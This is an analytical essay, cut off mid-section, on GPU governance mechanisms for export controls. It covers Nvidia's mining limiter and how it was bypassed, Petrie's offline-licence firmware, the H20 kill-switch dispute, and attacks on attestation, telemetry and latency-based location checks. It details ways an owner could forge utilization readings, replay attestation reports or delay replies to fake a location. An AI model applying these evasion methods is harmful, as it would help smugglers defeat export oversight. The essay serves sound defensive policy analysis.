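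The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. By mid-March, Nvidia had sent developers a driver, 470.05, that lacked the complete code for limiting mining, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* says that owners only had to install this driver to mine at full speed.

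The handshake probably worked as designed but didn't help, because 470.05 was a genuine Nvidia driver and would have passed any test of whether the driver came from Nvidia. A signature shows who approved a program but can't show that they approved the right one, so Nvidia could also sign the wrong GSP firmware by mistake.

Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia restored the limit with driver 466.27. Nvidia sold later cards with a limiter called Lite Hash Rate, which mining programs got around in stages. NBMiner recovered about 70% of a card's full speed. T-Rex left the Ethereum limit in place and used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time, so the card was fully used.

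In May 2022, about a year after the limiter reached most cards, the company NiceHash released mining software that restored full speed on nearly all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, which sped up from 77 million to about 108 million calculations per second. A 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which reportedly had a newer version of the limiter, did not improve. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions users whose RTX 3060 cards didn't improve either.

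Nvidia dropped the hashrate limiter in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes for driver 522.25 did not mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the removal with a test that mined a similar currency using an old driver and the new one.

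NiceHash delivered its bypass of the mining limiter in a mining program, which suggests that it did not need to alter signed firmware. The limiter had to detect one kind of calculation, and a programmer can rearrange a calculation to avoid detection. A rule against training large AI models on a chip would have the same weakness. A location check or a limit on total use would avoid it, because neither has to identify what the chip is calculating.

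### Virtual GPUs and clock speeds

Nvidia's virtual-GPU software did not officially support GeForce cards. In spring 2021 a developer called DualCoder released vgpu_unlock, a tool that enabled the software on some of them. The tool runs on the host, so the limit was probably in the host driver too. This inference is weak because host software can also get round a limit in another layer, as it did with direct transfers on the 4090.

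The restriction on clock speeds lasted much longer. Nvidia's GPUs had required signed firmware since 2014, and Nouveau's developers never found a way to run their own instead. The restriction eased only in January 2024, when Nouveau began using the GSP firmware, and only for cards with a GSP.

This is the best example of a limit in signed code that held, but it was not severely tested. Anyone who wanted full speed could install Nvidia's proprietary driver, so few people had a strong reason to attack the firmware. Nouveau's developers also wanted a driver that Linux distributions could ship openly, and they could not have built one on a stolen key or a fragile exploit.

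### Altering a check and avoiding it

Moving a check into signed firmware makes it harder to alter. Owners have been running altered kernel modules for years, but there is no public case of an owner running altered GSP firmware on an Nvidia GPU.

Putting a check in the GSP firmware doesn't necessarily make it harder to avoid, because the owner can get around it without breaking a signature. On an A100, the owner can switch the firmware off. On a GPU that needs the firmware, the owner can withhold whatever the check requires. For example, if the firmware measures location only when the host passes it a message from a landmark server, the owner can stop passing the messages. The owner may also find another way to do the work, as tinygrad did, or change the work so that the check doesn't recognize it, as the miners probably did.

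A security processor is a better place for a check in one respect, because a Hopper or Blackwell GPU can't start its GSP without the FSP. But a check that runs only at start-up would miss a licence that expires while the GPU is running, and an owner can leave a GPU running for months. This matters less for checking location, because moving a GPU to another country means disconnecting the power, and the check would run when someone turned it on again.

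To make a check hard to avoid, Nvidia would have to tie it to something the owner needs. Petrie suggests linking it to frequent operations that are difficult to disable. The firmware could, for example, stop a job's channels unless it had recently received a valid message. The owner could still withhold the message, but the GPU would then stop working. This design adds a shutdown function, which Nvidia and many of its customers object to.

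### Petrie's offline licence

Petrie's design takes this approach and builds on earlier proposals for *offline licensing*, in which an AI chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. His version needs no new hardware on a chip that already has firmware verification, rollback protection and secure storage for a record of used licences. He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six.

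A licence is a small signed file. It names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain amount of use, which Petrie measures in clock cycles. His example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip handles it as follows:

1. After starting, the firmware looks for a licence and verifies the regulator's signature. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so Nvidia's signature on the firmware protects it from change.
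2. It confirms that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number permanently, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip compute.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The record in step 3 prevents an owner from using one licence repeatedly. Ordinary flash memory would store it poorly, because the owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards. Petrie prefers spare fuses, which can't be reset, but thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each weekly licence took one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. Restarts would use them up faster, since the simplest version of the design discards the rest of a licence when the power goes off. Larger licences would save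 bits, but a smuggled chip could then run for longer before it needed another licence.

A chip without suitable storage could instead create a random request each time it starts, for the regulator to sign. An old reply would not match the new request. A data centre would need a reply from the regulator after every restart, although someone could carry the request out of an isolated site by hand.

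The H100's security features may not protect a licence check in the GSP firmware. Petrie concludes from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 appears to have the features he considers most important. But the brief describes rollback protection and key revocation for the ROM on the card, and these may not cover the GSP firmware, which comes from a file on the host. An H100 owner may also be able to switch the GSP firmware off. Nvidia would have to remove that option or put the shutdown function in code that the H100 always needs.

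Owners of GPUs already in use would also have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests that the US government could compel them to, or make the update a condition of favourable treatment when they buy more chips. Either approach could work on a large cloud company but probably not on a smuggler.

Petrie thinks the licensing firmware would be simpler than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. He accepts that an owner could tamper with the wires that feed the meter, and that physical attacks would remain possible. He aims to make these attacks too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

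*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes similar firmware that would disable a chip or limit its functions if it moved to an unauthorized area, lost its licence or detected tampering. Its stated aim is to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to provide perfect security or replace export controls. That aim is reasonable, because a check that a few expert groups can defeat at high cost per chip could still make most smuggling unprofitable. It is hard to achieve if software can defeat the check, because one person can write the software and everyone else can download it, as happened with the mining limiter.

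### Kill switches and the H20

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator cited US AI experts as saying Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The United States had recently cleared the H20 for export again, and members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. Transformer suggests that the bill added to China's concerns.

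No public evidence shows that the H20 has either feature. A remote shutdown command would also have to pass through the owner's software, and a hostile owner could make that software discard the command. Discarding messages wouldn't help the owner under Petrie's licence, because the chip stops when no message arrives.

Nvidia answered within about a week, in English and Chinese, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its GPUs contain any of the three and argues that they never should. The company points out that GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and says that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that attackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches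 in GPUs* adds that the company had money at stake, since it had estimated that halted H20 sales would cost it about $8 billion in expected revenue.

The single-point argument applies well to offline licensing. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could license any number of smuggled chips. If the regulator's system failed for longer than the current licences lasted, honest owners' GPUs would stop working. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that a thief would need more than one key and licensing could continue if one regulator were unavailable. A flaw in the firmware that checks the licences would still affect every chip that runs it.

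Nvidia's comparison with a secret backdoor fits Petrie's design less well, because the design is public and he wants independent reviewers to attack it before anyone relies on it. Nvidia has also sold cards with a built-in mining limiter that their owners could not officially turn off. The limiter slowed only one kind of work, so it was not a kill switch, but it was not optional software under the user's control either.

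Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a chip's rough location can be verified without adding a way to shut the chip down. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites a clause under which the bill does not require features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Software would locate the chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal, without reading the owner's data or affecting computation. The group says that prototypes already work on the H100 and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

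This answers the objection to kill switches, and it distinguishes the bill from both Petrie's design and *Superintelligence Strategy*. But the Action Fund also says that the chip's owner would control the software, and could therefore delete or alter it. The check therefore has to rely on the GPU's private key and the landmark server's clock, not on the software being unaltered. If the owner deletes the software, the server gets no valid reply.

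Someone then has to act on the missing reply. Under the bill, companies would notify the authorities when they had credible evidence that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't, but the chip would keep working. An established cloud company that wants to buy more GPUs would have a good reason to keep answering, but a shell company that has already sent its GPUs to China and closed down would not.

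## Testing what host software can forge

Even if Nvidia added a governance check to the GSP firmware, and the owner could neither alter the firmware nor run the GPU without it, host software would still carry every message to and from the firmware. An owner who had rebuilt the kernel module could give the check false information or change its results after it ran.

### Requests the host withholds or misuses

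If a modified driver discards a landmark server's number, the server's operator will notice because no signature arrives. An omission is much harder to notice when the host is supposed to start the exchange. For example, if a rule required the driver to report the start of each training run to the firmware, a modified driver would never send the report, and neither the firmware nor a regulator could detect that one was missing.

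Nvidia could discourage such omissions with a design like Petrie's licence, in which the GPU stops working if an expected message doesn't arrive.

The owner can also use a genuine firmware function for the wrong purpose. Suppose the firmware used one private key to sign both landmark servers' numbers and its own reports of how much work the GPU had done. The owner could write a false usage report, submit it in place of a server's number and get it signed. The usual defence is for the firmware to add a label such as "location reply" to whatever it signs, so that a regulator would reject a usage report with that label.

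### Time, network address and settings

A licence that expires on 1 March works only if the firmware can get the date. A GPU can count the seconds since it started, but no public evidence shows that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a battery-powered clock that keeps the date when the power is off. The date would probably have to come from the host, and the owner could set the host to report 1 February indefinitely.

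A signed time message would limit this. The firmware would send a random number to a regulator's server, which would return that number and the current time, signed together. The owner couldn't change the time or reuse an old message, but could delay the new one. If the server signs at time *T*, and the firmware receives the message *d* seconds after asking for it, the true time on arrival is between *T* and *T* + *d*. The firmware could measure *d* with its own counter, reject replies that take longer than a minute, and count forward from an accepted reply until the next restart.

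The firmware also has no network connection, so it can learn the computer's internet address only from host software. A regulator's server can see which address a message came from, but the owner can route the message through a computer in another country. Even honest location records contain errors. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) used timings from 169 measuring devices around the world to locate a rented GPU, and one device reported a time that was physically impossible from its registered position. Timed replies are better evidence than an address because the owner can't make a signal travel faster than light.

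At start-up, the driver sends the firmware a table of named settings. If a check depended on one of these settings, the owner would leave it off, and genuine firmware would run without the check. Nvidia could prevent this by making the check a fixed part of the signed code. Otherwise, the setting would have to appear in the GPU's attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, these reports can cover configuration as well as firmware, but a regulator would need to ask Nvidia whether they include that setting.

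### Messages out of order

Suppose a regulator signs a licence and, a week later, a message that cancels it. Both pass through the owner's computer, so the owner could deliver the cancellation before the licence, or deliver the licence again after the cancellation. A signature check would not catch this, because both messages have valid signatures. Numbering, as in Petrie's design, would help if the numbers covered cancellations as well as licences and the firmware stored the last number where the owner couldn't reset it.

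Messages in the GSP's queues already have sequence numbers, but host software sets the numbers on requests. The Nouveau driver can send some requests without one, according to Linux kernel documentation. Sequence numbers help software keep track of its messages, but they don't stop an owner from writing any number the firmware will accept.

Confidential computing mode protects the queues better, because the driver and the GSP encrypt what they send each other. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and the Ohio State University tested how much a hostile host could still see and change.

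### The IBM and Ohio State experiments

The researchers used a server with eight H100s and assigned one of them to a confidential virtual machine, because their system did not yet support confidential mode with several GPUs. They ran two such virtual machines, with drivers 550.54.15 and 570.86.15. Inside the virtual machine, they recorded messages using their altered kernel modules and decoded them with Nvidia's 1,588 command codes. From the host, they copied the unencrypted memory that the virtual machine and the GPU share.

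They identified six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What is protected | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue pointers, message headers and the table of page addresses |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Rough size, judging by the time taken |
| Memory faults | Details of the fault | A pointer that moves at each new fault |
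| Memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Most commands and data | Pointers and completion signals in SEC2's queue |
| Erasing GPU memory | Commands, against alteration only | The text of the commands, and the completion signals |
| CUDA work | Unknown, because the code is closed | Unknown |

An attacker on the host first has to find the GSP's queues in memory. This is easy because the first entry in the table of page addresses is the table's own address, so the attacker can check whether each 4,096-byte page starts with its own address. The virtual machines in the study had 64 gigabytes of memory each, so a full search would take about 17 million comparisons and probably finish in seconds.

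The queue pointers then show which message is next. Each header also gives the number of pieces in its message. When a message has more than one piece, the attacker can infer its command type with high accuracy.

The attacker might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers. Gu and colleagues infer this from the exposed pointers and do not report a successful attack of this kind. The GSP might reject a repeated message if the message's authentication data covers the sequence number. Gu and colleagues recommend that Nvidia encrypt the queue metadata as well as the contents.

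The researchers also timed the 4,394 memory transfers they logged through the GSP. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Someone watching the queue could use these timings to guess how much data was moving, but not to change the data.

Host software has a better chance of forging the completion signals. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, so it uses an unprotected signal to report that it has finished erasing memory. A hostile host could alter that signal, and perhaps make the driver proceed as if SEC2 had erased a customer's data when it hadn't.

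The researchers' register scan found 1,042 places that still returned values with the mode on. The scan only read the registers, so it can't show whether a host could affect the GPU by writing to them. It returned zeros for 99.78% of the reads, and each zero could come from a hidden register or from an address with no register.

### Why the encryption does not restrain an owner

Gu and colleagues tested attacks by an outsider on a driver that the virtual machine's user trusts. Under export controls, however, the GPU's owner may have written the driver.

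When confidential computing mode starts, the kernel module and the GSP carry out a *key exchange*. They send each other messages that let both calculate the same master secret, which nobody can calculate from the messages alone. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from this secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data. An owner who builds the kernel module can make it save the master secret to a file, but usually wouldn't need to, because the module could alter a request before encrypting it. The GSP would decrypt the altered request without detecting the change.

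The owner can also forge replies from the GSP. The GSP encrypts its replies with the same key the driver uses to decrypt them, so a modified driver could use its copy to write a false reply with correct authentication data. Even a complete recording of the encrypted traffic, together with the keys, would not prove to a regulator what the GSP sent. A signature made with the GPU's private key could prove it, because the driver has no copy of that key.

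The researchers had this kind of access themselves, since their altered encryption library let them see CUDA's session keys. If Nvidia fixed every weakness they found, cloud customers would be safer, but an owner with a modified driver could do as much as before.

A regulator could try to put the owner in the outsider's position by approving the virtual machine's software. Intel and AMD processors can sign a hash of a virtual machine's initial contents, so the regulator could accept only virtual machines that start with Nvidia's unmodified driver. The exposed queue pointers would then matter to the regulator as well. The arrangement would also require the main processor's protection to withstand someone with physical access. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues doubt that the protection would hold, citing repeated attacks on Intel's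 and AMD's protected environments, some of which work by disturbing the chip's voltage.

### Following a utilization figure to a dashboard

Suppose an H100 is busy 97% of the time with a forbidden training run, and the owner wants a remote dashboard to show 5%. The dashboard belongs to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service. NVIDIA says that the service gets its data from an agent, a small program on the host that uses other Nvidia software, including the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). The figure probably travels as follows, although some readings may skip step 5:

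| Step | Where it happens | How the owner could change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The GSP firmware reads the GPU's activity counters | GPU | Not with host software |
| 2. The reading arrives in the status queue | Host memory | Overwrite it, after decrypting it if necessary |
| 3. nvidia.ko passes it to the management library | Host | Rebuild the module |
| 4. The library returns or calculates a percentage | Host | Replace the library |
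| 5. DCGM stores the percentage | Host | Alter the stored value |
| 6. The agent collects it and prepares a report | Host | Rebuild the agent |
| 7. The report crosses the network | Owner's network, then the internet | Send a false report using the agent's login details |
| 8. The dashboard displays it | Nvidia's cloud | Not without breaking into Nvidia's systems |

The owner can forge the number by changing it in any one of six places. Nvidia's documentation shows roughly how easy some of these changes would be.

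In step 4, the library may calculate the utilization percentage itself. NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* explains that on Hopper and later GPUs, the library calculates some performance metrics from two samples, which it keeps in memory allocated by the calling program. If it calculates utilization this way, the percentage doesn't exist until the data has reached the host, so the firmware would have to sign the samples instead.

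For step 5, DCGM lets administrators enter false values to test their alarms. In an example from NVIDIA's *Error Injection*, the tester enters 99999 as the number of times the GPU had to resend data to the host, and DCGM warns that GPU 0 has a problem and recommends reconnecting the card. The documentation covers errors, temperature and power but doesn't mention utilization. An owner who couldn't inject a utilization figure could alter DCGM or move on to the agent.

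Changing the agent in step 6 may be the simplest option. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can audit it, but the owner can also edit it. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent collects power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and utilization. A careful owner would change all of these consistently, because a GPU that reported 5% utilization at nearly full power would look suspicious.

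According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the agent can also collect attestation evidence, but only from Blackwell and later GPUs outside confidential computing mode. The agent supports Hopper GPUs without attestation, so it would collect none from the H100 in this example. Even on a Blackwell GPU, an attestation report identifies the firmware but does not confirm the utilization figure.

False readings could defeat a promising way to detect AI training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses nine readings from Nvidia's management library, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They also tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or slowing the GPU's clock. The most effective disguises came from an evader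 who could study an earlier version of the classifier. A later, hardened version still detected 43–87% of these when it had not trained on the particular disguise.

All of those tests used genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that an adversary with enough privileges on the host "simply returns forged values". A recording of an ordinary inference job would probably be the easiest convincing forgery, since its readings would already agree with each other. To prevent forgery, Rahman and Tajdari call for a protected way to read the counters, signatures from a key in the hardware, and verified start-up of the monitoring software. Each signed report would also need a fresh random number, so that the owner couldn't replay an old report.

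### Measuring activity without the owner's software

A power meter can expose a false utilization figure if the owner doesn't control the meter. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by a desktop computer's GPU with a smart plug's readings of the whole computer's power, across 49 workloads. A regulator could make a similar comparison in a data centre, and would have good reason to send an inspector if the dashboard showed idle GPUs while their servers drew thousands of watts.

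Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project. Its planner warns that weaknesses in Nvidia's libraries and the operating system could let an evader insert false readings. The budget covers six RTX 3090 cards, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. Such sensors don't depend on the driver, but an owner left alone with them could heat, shield or unplug them, so they would need seals or regular inspection.

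Monfared and colleagues propose timing the GPU on work that a verifier chooses. They note that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's own counters, so their tests don't use those counters. The verifier sends a puzzle containing a fresh random number, checks the answer and measures how long the answer took. One type of puzzle requires multiplying large matrices, which uses the same specialized circuits as AI training. Others require a long sequence of steps that can't run in parallel, or fast access to data in the GPU's own memory.

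If a hidden training run is using the GPU, the puzzle should take longer. The verifier can also send enough puzzles to leave little capacity for anything else. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators rather than proof. The puzzles also use power and computing time that an honest owner would want for other work. An owner with 100 busy GPUs could cheat fairly easily by keeping one more of the same model idle and giving it the puzzles. The verifier would have to test all the registered GPUs at the same moment to expose this.

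### False names and imaginary GPUs

The GPU's model name also passes through the host before any tool displays it. Nvidia provides ways to simulate GPUs for developers who need to test programs without buying the hardware. NVIDIA's *Fake GPU Operator (Development / Testing)* describes a tool that makes GPUs appear on computers that have none, so that Nvidia's cluster software finds them and assigns them work. pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, lists a mock version of the management library's GPU functions. A program that uses the mock gets whatever answers the tester has chosen.

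In the Nvidia forum thread *GPU authenticity*, a buyer worried that two H100s might be counterfeit or refurbished. They questioned the cards' identification number and the warranty sticker over one screw on each card, which they would not expect on factory-sealed hardware. The advice was to put the GPU into confidential computing mode on a suitable Intel or AMD system and run attestation. Attestation tests whether the chip holds a genuine private key, which is much harder to copy than an identification number.

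Alpay and Alpay offer a test for customers who rent GPUs without access to attestation. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to read different parts of its memory. On an H200, the units fell into two groups of 66, and reading memory on the other group's side took 31 extra clock cycles. A B200 had two groups of 74 and a delay of 30 cycles, while a V100's units did not split into groups. A cloud company that charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have trouble hiding the substitution from a customer who ran the test.

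The method suits a customer who runs the test program personally, but an owner could run it once on a genuine GPU, save the measurements and return them whenever a regulator asked. Although the certificate's hashes reveal later changes to the data, an owner can make a consistent certificate from false data. Alpay and Alpay compared different products and rely on earlier research for evidence that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

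People have faked GPUs on a large scale to try to collect rewards for hardware they didn't have. The company io.net runs a marketplace where people rent out their GPUs and earn rewards in its cryptocurrency. In April 2024, its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

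Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some sellers offered virtualized GPUs for this purpose. Others used leaked user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on io.net's public list. The network had recently reported more than half a million machines. After running tests, the company counted 120,000 as verified, a number Protos also questioned.

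ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update, though reports of the low point differ. The drop included people with real GPUs who had not yet restarted and updated their software, so it doesn't measure how many GPUs were fake.

According to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, the company caught fakes by sending fast, heavy jobs to suspicious machines and banning those that couldn't finish. The same test would catch a smuggler who had shipped 1,000 GPUs to China and left behind only software that imitated them, but not one who forwarded the jobs to the real GPUs over the internet, unless the time limit was too short for the data to make the trip.

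## Judging a location check on rented servers

NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. Fleet Intelligence is meant to help these companies verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

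The GPU signs some of the information that Fleet Intelligence collects, and the rest comes from software that the provider controls. A regulator who wants to rely on the reported location needs to know whether the GPU signed it.

### Who has to use it

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and no list of GPU models. Nvidia says it "will require" location verification, although EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the requirement as already in force. Nvidia also hasn't said what happens to a provider that refuses. A shell company that buys servers and ships them on might avoid the rule by never presenting itself as a cloud provider.

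Companies that want more GPUs have a good reason to comply. In November, BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A server seller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped get its shipments approved.

On a *bare-metal* rental, the tenant gets a whole computer and can replace its operating system, while the provider keeps physical access, so either could remove or alter the monitoring software. A provider could install the software in good faith and then lose contact with it because a tenant wiped the disk.

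Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a GPU. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and they will pass a location check because they are in Malaysia. The November export rules address such remote access separately.

### What the agent sends

The customer installs Nvidia's open-source agent on each server. Nvidia says the agent uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and reads information without changing the system. It normally sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud, but it can also write them to files. This might suit a site with no internet connection, but the files can't be used for a location check that relies on network timing.

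The readings cover the GPUs and the server's processor, memory, disks and network. An owner could forge all of them by rebuilding the agent.

One way the service may get a server's location is from its *compute zones*, which group servers on the dashboard. NVIDIA describes a zone as including servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. The customer probably chooses the zone when enrolling a server. If so, the zone shows only where the customer says the server is.

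The second way is to time messages. EconoTimes reports that the service uses "communications latency" as well as telemetry to assess whether chips are where they should be. Neither Nvidia's launch post nor its overview of the agent describes a latency test. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

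### How an attestation report works

The strongest evidence in Fleet Intelligence is the GPU's signed attestation report. In general, a check of this kind runs as follows:

1. A verifier sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The GPU collects its *measurements*, which are hashes of its firmware and some of its settings. It signs them together with the challenge, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
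3. The agent sends the signed report to the verifier with a set of certificates. These link the GPU's public key to Nvidia, so the verifier can tell that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
4. The verifier confirms the signature, the certificates and the challenge, then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes that approved firmware should produce.
5. If everything matches, the verdict is a pass.

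In Fleet Intelligence, the verifier is Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. It returns a pass or fail to the dashboard, and the checks run daily or on demand.

The challenge stops an owner from submitting old reports only if the verifier chooses it. Nvidia's launch post doesn't mention where the challenge comes from. If the agent on the host chose it, an owner could collect 365 signed reports in Malaysia, ship the GPU to China and submit one saved report each day for a year. A regulator should confirm that the challenge comes from Nvidia's server and that the server rejects late replies.

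Fleet Intelligence offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper, although the H100 can produce attestation reports in confidential computing mode. A provider with 10,000 H100s would therefore meet the requirement to run Fleet Intelligence without giving Nvidia any signed report of which GPUs it has.

A daily check also leaves time to move a GPU. If a smuggler unplugs a GPU an hour after it passes on Monday morning, it won't miss a report until Tuesday, when it could already be on an aeroplane. Servers also go offline for repairs, so Nvidia or BIS would need a rule for how many missed days prompt a visit.

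### Whether the report covers the GSP firmware

In confidential computing mode, the GPU's attestation report identifies the driver and firmware versions, according to Gu and colleagues. However, Fleet Intelligence collects attestation evidence from GPUs running outside that mode, and Nvidia has not said publicly whether that evidence includes a measurement of the GSP firmware.

Nvidia describes the reference values as "structures generated as part of vBIOS builds", which suggests that they may not cover the GSP firmware. That firmware comes with the driver, not with the vBIOS on the card. A list of hashes for one vBIOS release would not normally include every GSP firmware release that might run on the same card. Nvidia could be using a second list for the driver's files without mentioning it.

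If the reports don't measure the GSP firmware, an owner whose chip accepts old versions could load a version without a location check and still pass.

An auditor with one Blackwell GPU could test whether its attestation report covers the GSP firmware. The auditor would collect a report, install a different driver release without updating the vBIOS, and collect a second report. If every measurement stayed the same, that would mean that the report does not cover the GSP firmware. If a measurement changed, that would mean that the report covers something in the driver package, but the auditor would still have to find out whether it was the GSP firmware or the FMC that loads it.

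### How far away a reply can come from

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a message's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, it spends at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the responder is within 1,000 kilometres. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

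This limit assumes the whole route is ordinary fibre. Microwave links and hollow-core fibre carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 150 kilometres per millisecond.

The nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Kuala Lumpur is the island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away. The table shows what different reply times to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would prove.

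| Round trip | Greatest distance in ordinary fibre | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | Rules out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal used ordinary fibre |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km | Anywhere on Earth | No |

A reply in less than about 12.5 milliseconds rules out Hainan at either speed. A computer in Kuala Lumpur should easily reply that fast. The test is much harder to pass near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China at the speed of light in a vacuum.

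According to Voltgrid News, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says this method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Light in fibre travels that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so any longer unexplained delay makes the location estimate less accurate than that.

The owner can always add delay by holding a message or sending it on a detour, which makes the GPU look farther from the server. The owner can't make the GPU look nearer unless something closer to the server answers in its place.

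But a GPU that delays its reply to look farther from one place can look closer to another. Suppose the only landmark server is in Tokyo, about 1,800 kilometres from Shanghai and 5,300 from Kuala Lumpur. A GPU in Shanghai could appear to be in Kuala Lumpur by waiting an extra 35 milliseconds before replying. The regulator therefore needs a server near where the GPU is supposed to be, and should accept only a fast reply to it.

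### If the GPU signs the timed reply

Nvidia has not said publicly whether the GPU signs the reply that Fleet Intelligence times or the host agent sends it unsigned, and the two designs give very different protection.

In the first design, the server stops timing only when the GPU's signature arrives, so a response fast enough to pass limits how far away whatever holds the private key can be. Forwarding the challenge to a GPU in China doesn't help the owner, because the measured time includes the round trip.

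Signing adds to the response time, and Nvidia hasn't published how long its GPUs take to sign. Dedicated circuits can produce a signature in about a millisecond, while a small processor without them may need hundreds. Suppose the messages spend 4 milliseconds on the network. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the total is 6, and the GPU is within 600 kilometres at fibre speed. If signing takes 50 milliseconds, the total is 54, and the GPU could be anywhere within 5,400 kilometres, including Beijing.

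The server could subtract the shortest time that model of GPU needs to sign from the total reply time. If Nvidia measured a minimum of 49 milliseconds, a 54-millisecond reply would leave 5 for the round trip and put the GPU within 500 kilometres. This works only if the owner can't make the GPU sign faster. If the owner could run the signing processor 10% faster, a 200-millisecond signature would take about 182. Those 18 milliseconds would let the owner keep the GPU an extra 1,800 kilometres of fibre away, nearly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Hainan, without the check detecting it.

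*Distance bounding*, a cryptographic technique from the early 1990s, keeps slow signatures out of the timed part of the test. In one version, the GPU chooses a secret beforehand and sends the server a signed hash of it, so it can't change the secret later. The server then starts the clock and sends a challenge. The GPU replies with a hash of the challenge and the secret, which is quick to calculate. After the clock stops, the GPU reveals the secret and the server checks the reply.

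The secret has to stay inside the GPU until the timed part ends. If the host driver could read it, the owner could copy it to a computer in Kuala Lumpur that would answer in place of a GPU in Shanghai. Nvidia would need to put this step in signed firmware, and nothing public suggests that Fleet Intelligence works this way.

### If the host agent sends it

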